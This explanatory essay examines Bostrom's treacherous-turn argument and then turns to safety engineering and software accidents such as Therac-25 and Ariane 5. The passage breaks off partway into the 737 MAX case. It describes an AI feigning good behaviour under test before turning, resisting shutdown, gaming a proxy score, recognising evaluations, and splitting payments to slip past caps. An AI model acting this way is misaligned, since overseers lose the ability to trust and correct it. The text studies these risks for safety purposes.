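A manager who lets an agent control payments because it handled files well is relying on its record. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued that a good record can mislead people once a machine is clever enough. He made the case through a story in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which appears in the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many fields.

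### Bostrom's story

Over some decades, automation spreads to trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. It mostly works, but accidents happen. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame the machines' errors of judgement. Some people want tighter regulation, and others want smarter systems with more common sense.

As engineers make automated systems smarter, the systems cause fewer accidents. Cars crash less often, and military robots with better aim kill fewer bystanders. People conclude from good data that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

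Then a research group makes progress on general machine intelligence and tests its system in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the system from affecting the outside world. The system behaves better as the researchers make it more intelligent. Anyone who objects is in a weak position, because earlier alarmists were wrong, large industries depend on the technology, and the field has worked towards this moment for most of a century. The researchers let the system out, and disaster follows.

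Bostrom argues that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". Extra intelligence first removes blunders, but later it gives the system new ways to achieve its goal, which may differ from what its makers wanted. He calls this change the treacherous turn. A weak AI cooperates, and gets better at cooperating as it improves, until it is strong enough to pursue its own goal even if people object.

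Bostrom can accept most of the case for smarter machines, including the claim that common sense prevents crashes. He disputes only the extrapolation to machines that could overpower their makers, because the record of cars and drones comes from machines that could not have done so, whatever their goals.

### Two routes to the turn

One possibility is that the system behaves well strategically while it is weak. It already has a goal that people would reject, and it can predict that they would shut it down or retrain it if they found out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this to *King Lear*, in which two daughters flatter their father while he divides his kingdom and turn on him once they have it.

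Bostrom adds that a strategic system does not have to care about its own survival. It might accept shutdown if it expected its makers to build a successor with a similar goal. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it would trust their next design more.

A system can also become harmful without any earlier deceit, by discovering a new way to achieve its goal. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being charming and earning money. It gets better at all of these until it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably.

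A system could also discover the electrodes too early to get away with using them, and keep quiet until it was stronger. But the two routes call for different precautions. An inspector who could read a system's plans might catch a system that was biding its time before it acted. If the same inspector examined the sponsor's assistant a week before its discovery, they would find a badly stated goal but no plan to do harm.

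### Three plans

To see how both routes work, suppose a system chooses between plans by their proxy scores. A plan's true value is how good its result would be for the people it affects.

| Plan | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 7 |
| C | 12 | −20 |

A very weak system finds only plan A, which is worth 5 to people. A better system also finds B and picks it because it scores B at 8 and A at 5. B is worth 7 to people, so the smarter system is safer. A strong system also finds C and picks it. C is worth -20 to people, whereas extending the trend from 5 to 7 would have predicted about 9.

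Nothing went wrong with the system's reasoning, and its goal never changed. This is the discovery route, with C as the electrodes.

If the system chooses by true value instead, the strong version still picks B even after finding C. A longer list of plans can never make such a system choose worse, because its old plan is still on the list. This assumes it judges true values correctly, which more intelligence should help with. Domingos was right to want more intelligence for a system of this kind.

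A system might also give some weight to both. Suppose it ranks plans by the proxy score plus *w* times the true value. It prefers B to C when

8 + 7*w* > 12 − 20*w*

which means that *w* must be more than 4/27, or about 0.15. A little concern for people is enough here. But suppose a still stronger system finds a plan D with a proxy score of 100 and a true value of −50. To prefer B to D, it needs a *w* above 92/57, or about 1.6. A weight that was ample for the short list is far too small for the longer one.

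The strategic route needs a second round. Suppose people test the system for one round, shut it down if it picks C, and otherwise release it for one more round. Picking C in the test earns 12 points in total, and picking B in both rounds earns 16. Picking B in the test and C after release earns 20, so a system that maximises its total score will do that.

To do this, it must be able to tell the test from the release, and its goal must extend beyond the current round. People must also be unable to stop it in time. If they could still shut it down after release, and it expected ten more rounds, picking C immediately would earn only 12 points, while picking B every time would earn 80. A working off switch would therefore keep even this system picking B until the last round.

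The numbers are invented, and a real system may not have a plan like C available. For example, a sprinkler controller that can only open and close a valve can't do much worse than flood the garden.

### Almost any goal with almost any intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis explains why a highly intelligent system might still choose by a bad proxy. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, which is a goal the system pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other.

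Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, defended the thesis in the IEEE Spectrum article. He wrote that a self-driving car that becomes a better driver will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. He regards the thesis as a given for engineers who train systems by reward, because their algorithms accept any reward signal.

The thesis only concerns what is possible, and a possible bad goal may still be unlikely. The philosopher Nicholas Agar made this point in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016). He argued that Bostrom's thought experiments support the claim that people could do little against a superintelligence that wanted them extinct, but not the claim that AI research is likely to produce one. Agar noted that psychopathic murderers show that a human mind can be extremely malicious, yet parents do not conclude that raising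 children well is useless.

Agar is right about the logic. To show that the danger is likely, Bostrom's side also needs a reason to expect makers to get the goal wrong.

### Knowing and caring

Pinker had objected that a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains would not misunderstand a simple request. But the strong system in the three-plan example need not misunderstand anything. It may know that C is worth −20 to people and be able to explain why they would hate it, without that knowledge affecting its choice. For a machine, "caring" about something can simply mean that it affects which plan the machine picks.

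Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave this reply its slogan, "the genie knows, but doesn't care", in an essay answering Loosemore. Bensinger's genie follows the goal in its program too exactly, without caring what the programmers meant by it. Barnett pointed out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that people often misread the slogan as being about a disobedient machine.

An obvious fix is to add an instruction such as "when you are clever enough to understand what we meant, do that instead". Bensinger replied that the programmers have to code this instruction at the start, when the machine cannot yet understand it. They would have to describe "what we meant" in terms the early machine can use. If the description is wrong, the later machine may recognise the error and still have no reason to correct it.

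Yudkowsky had imagined a similar repair in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. His wish-granting machine has a Regret Button, and it treats any future in which the user presses the button as extremely bad. In one possible future, a burning beam crushes the user before they can press it. That future gets a very high score, because the score depends on whether the user presses the button and not on whether they have regrets.

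The roboticist Rodney Brooks made an objection like Pinker's. He thought a program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people gave it would have to understand the problems it was causing them. Russell answered in IEEE Spectrum that the program might well understand those problems, but if its goals omit them, they are "none of its concern".

Human behavior shows that understanding a goal does not guarantee caring about it. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes MIRI's observation, from its 2017 research agenda, that people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable do not then give up contraception. But evolution could not notice the contraceptives and retrain the species, while AI developers can watch what a model does and train it again. The example is therefore a poor guide to how often machines that people train will understand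 a goal without caring about it.

### Which side does Pinker's premise help?

Pinker himself wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast debate *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI*, he called the orthogonality thesis a "fancy-schmancy" way of referring to David Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence.

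Both sides accept the premise. It supports Pinker's argument against the fear that intelligence brings ambition, but it also implies that intelligence does not bring kindness. It therefore supports Bostrom's view that making a machine smarter is not enough to make it safe.

Pinker offered a way to get from reason to morality. Someone who has to persuade other people can't insist that only their own interests matter, because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you". But he applied this to those whose interests depend on how others treat them. That includes a weak AI, which needs people's cooperation, but not the kind Bostrom worries about, which is strong enough to ignore people.

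Russell thinks a machine might resist shutdown without any built-in will to live, because it can't achieve its goal when it is off. Pinker replied that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it in a toilet, and that a bee will sting to protect its colony even though stinging kills it. The iPhone is a poor test because it makes no plans. The bee shows that a creature can serve a goal by dying, but Bostrom already allows for that when he describes an AI that accepts shutdown for the sake of its successor.

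Pinker and Russell disagreed most over how many goals a machine would have. Pinker said that even stupid artefacts have several. A car, for example, has brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. He called a machine that pursued one goal regardless of everything else "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because they add up to a single ranking of possible futures, and that ranking will omit things people care about. Nobody would think to list the colour of the sky, for example, but many people would be upset if a machine changed it.

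Russell added that a powerful optimiser will typically push anything left out of its goals to an extreme. Suppose a garden controller's score counts how green the lawn is but not the water bill. It will use any amount of water to make the grass very slightly greener. The owner can add the bill to the score, but the controller may still flood the neighbour's cellar. Russell's point gave Bostrom's side the reason they needed to expect that makers would get the goal wrong.

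Part of the dispute was over the word "intelligent," which Russell complained Pinker used to mean that a machine behaves as people would wish. In that sense, smarter machines are safer by definition, and the difficulty is building them. Pinker's stronger, practical reply was that investors were not paying for machines with the single task of curing cancer and the power to kidnap people. This is reassuring only while people continue to limit what they let machines do.

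Russell did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, followed by either a solution or strict limits on further development. He wanted people to discuss such failures so that engineers could prevent them, but Pinker thought the discussion drew talented people away from problems like climate change.

Russell's proposed remedy is a machine that takes into account its uncertainty about what people want. Faced with plan C, it might doubt that a score of 12 reflected anyone's wishes and ask people what they wanted. He acknowledged that this design could fail too, for instance if the machine changed people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

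### Can a good record count for anything?

A common complaint about the treacherous turn is that it can explain away any evidence, since a system that behaves badly is dangerous and one that behaves well may be pretending. On this reasoning, no amount of good behaviour could rule out that a system already in use is waiting for its chance.

Good behaviour on a test is evidence of safety to the extent that the test can catch a system that is only pretending to be safe. Suppose people start with a 10% suspicion that a system is pretending. If a pretender would pass the test as reliably as a safe system, the suspicion stays at 10% after a pass. If a safe system would always pass but a pretender would fail half the time, a pass lowers the suspicion to about 5%. Repeating the test may add little, because a pretender that passes once can probably pass again in the same way.

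In Bostrom's story, a system passes every test because it is already very good at concealment. Real systems improve in steps, so some should be clever enough to try deception but too clumsy to succeed. If developers searched hard for such attempts over many generations of increasingly capable models and found none, that would be evidence against the strategic route. It would be weaker evidence against discovery, because a system that has not found plan C has nothing to conceal.

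The complaint is fair when someone treats good behaviour as a sign of treachery. The story only gives a reason to discount a good record, and we need other evidence to judge whether a particular machine is likely to turn treacherous.

### Goals learned from human text

Bensinger's argument assumes that programmers write the goal before the machine understands people. Today's language models instead start their training on a vast amount of human writing, from which they must learn early on what people mean by "helpful", "harmless" and "honest". *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* uses this to argue against the view that advanced AI would have motives alien to ours, but grants that a model can know what these words mean without being motivated by them.

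This is a serious objection to the original story. Developers no longer have to define helpfulness in code, because they can train a model that already has the concept. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted AI would handle language this well this early, and that this had changed some of their views.

Developers still have to connect the model's concept of helpfulness to its behaviour, which they do partly by rewarding answers that look helpful to a person or a scoring program. Looking helpful is a proxy for being helpful, so a model that learns to be helpful and a model that learns to get high ratings will behave alike until they find a plan that earns a high rating without helping anyone. Learning from human text probably makes decent goals much more likely than if goals were random, but human text also describes people who flatter and deceive.

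### Clumsy machines first

Agar expected people to catch bad goals early because machines would be clumsy before they were capable. His example was Watson, the *Jeopardy!* champion, which could name New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. A faulty floor-cleaning robot might start ramming people, and its makers would notice and fix it. A computer assigned to study cancer might start trying to cause it, but people would notice when it advised everyone to smoke and use sunbeds. Engineers would have many chances to try again, and unlike parents raising a child, they could rewrite the code.

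This answers the strategic route well if clumsiness lasts long enough, but it works less well for discovery. Agar's cancer computer has a terrible goal from the start, so its early behaviour reveals the problem, but the sponsor's assistant at first does exactly what everyone wants. Tests can miss even simple faults. As Russell told Pinker, Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a bug in the arithmetic circuitry.

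AI models have since become less clumsy, and their makers' reports partly support Agar. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned it had released, meaning the one whose conduct best matched what Anthropic intended. The model was also more capable than any earlier one, and people gave it more autonomy. In another assessment, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which is the kind of correction Agar predicted.

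The same improvement would also appear in the first half of Bostrom's story. It has not been perfectly steady, since Anthropic rated the later Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment. These ratings are also Anthropic's assessments of its own products.

Anthropic believed that Mythos Preview, despite its good conduct, carried the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's analogy of a seasoned mountain guide who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice. The guide has no hidden goal, so the analogy supports the simpler claim that a capable system can do more harm when it fails, which would be true even if nothing like a treacherous turn ever occurred.

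### What could count against the view

The evaluation team of TrojAI, a research programme on hidden behaviours in AI models, tried to produce a treacherous turn using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The team built simple environments with something to represent an observer, and set the rewards to favour such a turn. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports that no turn arose naturally, but that the team could easily plant similar behaviour by tampering with the training data or by training a program to imitate examples of it.

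The result counts against the idea that a reward for treachery is enough to produce it. It provides little evidence about highly capable systems, since Bostrom expects weak ones to behave well. It also suggests a way to test detection tools, because researchers who build a treacherous turn into a system know it is there and can check whether the tools find it.

The evidence against the strategic route would be stronger if capable models behaved just as well when they had good reason to think that nobody was watching and that they would gain from misconduct. Testing this is becoming harder. Anthropic reported some concerning hints that Opus 4.8 can recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. A strategic system would need this ability, but a model can have it without using it to deceive anyone.

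If the discovery route is right, a stronger model should game its specification more than a weaker one given the same job and the same flawed score. Experimenters can test this on today's models. If stronger models can find plans that nobody intended but reliably reject them, then either Bostrom's pivot point is further away than he feared, or the models have learned to choose by something closer to true value.

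## The case that safety depends on the whole system, not the machine's intelligence

Pinker and Bostrom disagree about what a more intelligent machine would choose to do. Safety engineers tend to start by asking what would prevent harm if some part of the system, human or machine, chose badly. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who had worked on the subject for about thirty years, made the case for this approach in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

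She argues that accidents happen when the controls on a process are inadequate, often with every part working as specified. When NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander, for example, the landing legs and the software had each met their requirements. The legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was expected. The software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its programmers had understood them, and shut off the engines, causing the probe to crash.

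Leveson therefore separates safety from reliability. A reliable part meets its requirements, while a safe system avoids unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make its product for years while leaking poison. The two aims can even conflict, since a stronger tank bursts less often but may burst at a higher pressure and do more damage.

### The control loop

In Leveson's account, every controller works in a loop. It has rules for deciding what to do and a model of the process it controls, which can be as simple as a thermostat's record of the current and desired temperatures. Its commands change the process, and feedback from the process updates the model. A sprinkler on a clock timer gets no feedback, so it can't detect whether any water came out.

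Each part of the loop can go wrong. The rules may suit conditions that no longer hold. Engineers who analysed the hazards of pacemakers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly while a doctor programmed the device, but doctors later gave pacemakers to children. The model may be wrong, as the lander's was when it registered a landing during its descent. Leveson considers this kind of mismatch the usual cause of accidents in which no part fails.

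Bad feedback may hide the fact that a command had no effect. In one US Air Force system, an operator sent a command to open a relief valve, and two lights on the control board indicated that it had opened. The valve had stayed shut, but the circuit registered only that the signal had reached it. The operator therefore left the backup valve shut, and the system exploded. An earlier safety study had put a low probability on both valves failing at once, but it had ignored possible mistakes in the wiring design.

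The controller can also be a person. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member responsible for closing the doors was asleep, and the officer who should have stayed to check them had returned to the wheelhouse to keep to the schedule. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light to show whether they were closed. Greater intelligence would not have given him a better view, though he might have sent someone to look if he had been more suspicious.

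Intelligence can make up for some poor feedback. A smarter lander might have checked the touchdown signal against its altitude and rejected the signal. But the engineers could have done the same by having the software ignore signals from the legs until they had finished unfolding. Such fixes often take little work once someone has noticed the gap, though gaps are much easier to notice after a crash.

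A weakness of Leveson's theory is that no accident could disprove it if an accident is by definition a loss that the controls failed to prevent. A fairer test is whether engineers who use her methods find more hazards before accidents happen. She reports that her approach has been more effective and cheaper than older techniques, but she was assessing her own work.

### Accidents that nobody could foresee

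The sociologist Charles Perrow was less hopeful. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* summarises the book's opening example. On the morning of an interview, someone's coffee pot cracks, their keys are locked in the car, the neighbour's car won't start and the buses are on strike. Each failure is trivial and has a backup, but together they leave the person no way to get to the interview.

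Perrow thought two properties made such accidents inevitable in some technologies. One is interactive complexity, which means parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, which means a change in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. He wrote of Three Mile Island that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

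Adding a safety device may not help, because the device is one more part that can interact with the rest of the system. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. An intelligent supervisor program would be another such part. Williams and Yampolskiy expect that giving AI a broader role will make systems harder for operators to understand, and so cause more of the kind of accident Perrow described.

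Perrow concluded that people should not build systems of this type if an accident would be catastrophic. Dulac, Marais and Leveson reply in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that he considered only one remedy, adding backups. Engineers can also simplify a design or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. Shipbuilders can also provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking.

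Perrow's theory is hard to test because, as *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out, a clean record never rules out a later accident. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, adds that the theory's concepts are poorly defined and that it covers very few accidents. Calling an accident "inevitable" also means little without a time span. A plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year will have one eventually if it runs forever, but over a working life of 30 years the chance is about 0.3%. Perrow's two properties are more useful for deciding what to reduce in a system than for predicting accidents.

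### The person who takes over

Many automated systems rely on a human to step in when they fail. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that person may be unable to help. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch for trouble and then take control.

Operators need practice to take control of an industrial process. An experienced operator moves it to a new setting smoothly, in few steps, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. The skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a novice again. Yet he takes over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. He also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. In manually run plants, operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Bainbridge worried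 that the first automated plants were relying on skills operators had learned by running plants by hand, which later operators would never learn.

Watching an automatic system is no easier. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and thought the most successful ones might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely get to practise.

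Her half-hour limit comes from studies of attention such as Norman Mackworth's in 1950. The experiments she cites on people working alongside automation had mixed results. In Ephrath's experiment, performance was worse with a computer's help, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single variable better by hand, but that overall control in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. Pilots questioned by Johannsen and Rouse reported planning less deeply under autopilot when conditions outside were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, so automation can free attention as well as reduce it.

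Bainbridge gives no figure for how many failures bored operators miss, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an old controller fails once in 100 hours and its alert operator catches nine failures in ten. Its replacement fails once in 10,000 hours, but the operator has lost practice and catches only three in ten. Uncaught failures fall from one in 1,000 hours to about one in 14,000. The new controller fails 100 times less often, but the plant is only about 14 times safer.

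### Limits that do not need judgement

Leveson's first choice is to eliminate a hazard through design. If that isn't possible, engineers should make the hazard less likely, then reduce the damage it can do, and finally plan for the emergency.

She illustrates the advantage of simple protection with a high-voltage outlet behind a door. If the circuit runs through the door, opening the door cuts the power. This is an interlock, a device that makes an action impossible while a certain condition holds. A computerised version would need a sensor to detect the open door and a controller to send a command, either of which could fail. An interlock protects best when it is independent of the machine it guards. The makers of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave up that independence when they replaced hardware interlocks with software.

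Harper's 2000 paper *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* passed on similar advice from fellow engineers. An engineer whose customer wanted AI in a system that could kill people should first try to design the AI out. If the customer refused, the engineer should isolate the AI or interlock it with components that contained no AI. If that was impossible, the engineer should withdraw from the project. The second option is attractive because the engineer doesn't need to understand how the AI reaches its decisions.

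The same approach works for the office agent once its manager puts it in charge of payments. She could cap each payment at $500, allow ten an hour and review the list of payments every four hours. The agent can then lose at most $20,000 between reviews, however badly it reasons. If the bank also holds every payment for a day, she can cancel the bad ones, as long as she reads the list. Unlike a review, a cap still works when nobody is paying attention.

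The company that sells the agent can also limit exposure by releasing it in stages. If it offers the agent to 100 customers for a month before offering it to 10,000, a fault that appears at the end of the month will affect only 100 firms. A month's trial would still miss a fault that appears only when firms close their accounts for the year.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extended this thinking to AI as a whole in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because new methods, useful applications and widespread adoption each arrive at their own pace. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They envision a world with advanced AI in which people and organisations stay in control, and a growing share of people's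 work is controlling AI.

Proponents of this view think the risk depends more on a system's power than on its intelligence, according to a summary in Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*. They point to existing safeguards such as audits, failsafes and circuit breakers, which halt a process when it goes outside set bounds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see a drawback in relying on a machine's judgement. To tell whether a request is harmful, an AI model may need a lot of information about the user and the situation. Giving the model that information breaks a basic rule of computer security called least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access its task requires. It also gives thieves more to steal. This conflicts with the case for smarter machines, since the office agent could discover that the billing program needed an old file only because it had permission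 to search the firm's other programs.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more jobs to consist of supervising AI, which Bainbridge thought humans do badly. They therefore need most of the protection to come from safeguards that do not depend on someone watching a screen.

Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, responds to a critic who accepts their economic forecast but not their view of the risks. The critic argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because new abilities emerge in it, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, including restrictions on what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, so it can withstand and recover from harm. They acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, which weakens their case in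 practice because these measures can't protect people until they are funded.

### When the limit is careless

Someone has to specify a limit, and they can get it wrong. Harper describes an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in severe weather on 14 September 1993. Air traffic control had misinformed the pilots about the wind, so they came in too fast and at the wrong angle. The wings were still producing lift, which left the aircraft's weight unevenly spread over its wheels. A safeguard prevented the wheel brakes and the spoilers (wing panels that slow an aircraft and reduce its lift) from operating until sensors registered enough weight on the wheels. By the time the brakes and spoilers operated, too little runway remained, and the aircraft ran off the end.

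The safeguard had a sensible purpose, because spoilers that open fully in flight can cause a crash. Harper, who relied partly on his memory of press reports, saw no flaw in the design. He thought braking on unevenly loaded wheels might have sent the aircraft off the side of the runway instead. As an example of a faulty model, Leveson lists a similar case in which a computer that has not registered a landing overrides the pilots' attempts to brake. Even if Harper is right about the brakes, the rule used weight on the wheels as a proxy for having landed, and the proxy failed at Warsaw when the pilots needed to slow down.

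Limits can also contradict each other. Leveson gives the example of automatic train doors, which must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. Similarly, the $500 cap on payments would block a $5,000 repair on the day the office boiler bursts. The cap is itself a careless system, since it applies whether or not the manager's assumptions still hold. She can add an exception for emergencies, but then somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency.

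The best argument for simple limits is that people can check them. A programmer can read the line of code that sets the cap and test payments of $499.99, $500 and $500.01. Nobody could write a complete set of tests for the instruction "make no payment the manager would object to". Checking the code doesn't show that $500 is the right figure, but the manager can see the figure and dispute it before anything goes wrong.

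A capable agent might pay the $5,000 bill in ten instalments of $500 and finish within the hour without breaking either limit. The manager could add a daily maximum for each supplier, but the agent might find a way around that too. The more capable the agent, the more workarounds she has to foresee, so whether the limits hold still depends on the agent's intelligence. She would do better to give the agent a separate account containing $5,000 and no access to any other. The agent could still waste all of that money, but it could not spend more, however cleverly it divided the payments.

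## Accidents caused by conventional software

The manager who gives her payments agent a separate account relies on a simple limit instead of a more intelligent agent. Past software accidents show how often such a simple measure would have been enough. Six accidents between 1985 and 2025 are useful cases because investigators or the companies involved worked out in detail what went wrong. The programs at fault followed rules that people had written, and none could have explained what it was doing or why.

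### Four questions to ask of an accident

To find out whether more intelligence would have prevented an accident, one can ask:

1. What would the system have needed to know?
2. Could it have known it?
3. Did it have the time and the authority to act?
4. Would a simple check have done as well?

"Know" here means only that the system had the information in its memory or could get it from a sensor or another system. A simple check is a rule that people can write in advance and that works without understanding the situation, such as "stop if the two readings differ".

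An accident supports the case for smarter machines if the system had access to enough information and had time to act, and no simple check would have prevented it. Suppose a translation program drops the word "not" from a warning on a medicine leaflet. The program has all the information it needs in the original text, and it has plenty of time. A short rule would miss many such mistakes, while a program that understood the leaflet could catch them. Intelligence would not have helped if the information was out of reach, as when a sprinkler with no rain sensor runs in the rain. If a simple check would have worked, a smarter machine might have worked too, but the check is usually cheaper and people can inspect it.

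The fourth question is open to hindsight, so it also matters whether engineers had any reason to think of the check beforehand.

### Software from older machines

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. An operator entered the beam type, energy and dose, and the software set up the machine to match. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator, who was experienced and typed fast, entered "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed the mistake, and went back and changed it to "e" for electrons. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on.

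One part of the program had already read the first entry, set the beam for X-rays and stopped checking for changes. Another part read the corrected entry and moved a turntable in the beam's path to the position for electrons. The program did not compare the two settings. The patient should have received a dose of 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second.

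The console showed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received far less than the prescribed dose. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the patient felt a second shock. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later. In April the same sequence of keystrokes caused an overdose to a second patient at Tyler, who died three weeks later. In all, six patients received massive overdoses from Therac-25 machines between June 1985 and January 1987.

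This was a coding fault, because the software was supposed to set up the beam that the operator finally chose. The machine had both settings in its memory before she pressed the button, and it could have kept the beam off. A more intelligent controller might have noticed the mismatch, but a line of code that compared the settings would also have caught it.

An older model, the Therac-20, is unusually good evidence for the simpler remedy. It had the same bug, but also independent circuits that kept the beam off when the settings were wrong. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, fuses sometimes blew three times a week when a new class arrived. The centre's physicist traced this to the odd ways beginners edited their entries. The bug was only a nuisance on the Therac-20, whereas it killed patients on the Therac-25, although neither machine was more intelligent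 in any useful sense.

Finding the right repair took a long time. After an earlier overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the manufacturer blamed a faulty switch and told hospitals that its changes had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, relied on that claim when they ruled out an overdose in a patient with unexplained burns. Engineers sent to Tyler tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. The hospital's physicist reproduced it after the second accident, once he had practised until he could type fast enough. The manufacturer recalled the machines in 1987 and added hardware safeguards. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

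The Therac-25's software came partly from earlier models, and people tend to trust software that has already been used a lot. Leveson and Turner called this trust naive: "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used". The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, is an even clearer example, because its guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4.

According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in a routine that aligned the guidance unit's sensors before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. Ariane 4's engineers let it keep running after lift-off so that, if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, they could restart the countdown without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but its developers kept it, presumably because they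 did not want to change software that worked.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after engine ignition began, a number related to this speed grew too large to store as a 16-bit integer, which has a maximum value of 32,767. The guidance unit reported the error and shut down its processor, as its specification required for any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason about a twentieth of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated the error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sideways into the airflow and broke up, and its self-destruct system destroyed what remained. The launch carried no crew, but the payload was lost.

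The supplier of the guidance unit had followed its instructions, so this was a specification failure. It was also misplaced use, since the software suited Ariane 4. The engineers had identified seven variables that might grow too large, but they protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They believed the other three could not get big enough to matter. There is no evidence that they checked this against Ariane 5's planned flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

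To save the rocket, the guidance unit needed to detect that the oversized number no longer mattered after liftoff. It measured the rocket's motion, so it had the information to do this. A more intelligent unit might have succeeded, but the specification did not allow it to keep running. More intelligence in the main computer would have come too late. With both guidance units off, the main computer had no reliable information about which way the rocket was pointing. The units could not restart in flight, and the rocket had about two seconds left.

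One simple remedy was to limit the number's size. Another was to switch off the routine at lift-off, which was the board's first recommendation. The board found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. It recommended that specifications include the flight path and that sensors keep sending their best estimates when something goes wrong.

This case also shows a limit of simple checks, though. The software detected the oversized number, but engineers had programmed it to respond by shutting down, and that response caused the harm. Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware failure, because a healthy backup can take over, but here the backup had the same design error.

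### One sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX also had two sensors, one on each side of its nose, to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, relied on only one of them at a time. Boeing designed this software to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose pointed too high, as AirlineRatings explains. MCAS did this by pushing the nose down, based on that sensor's reading.

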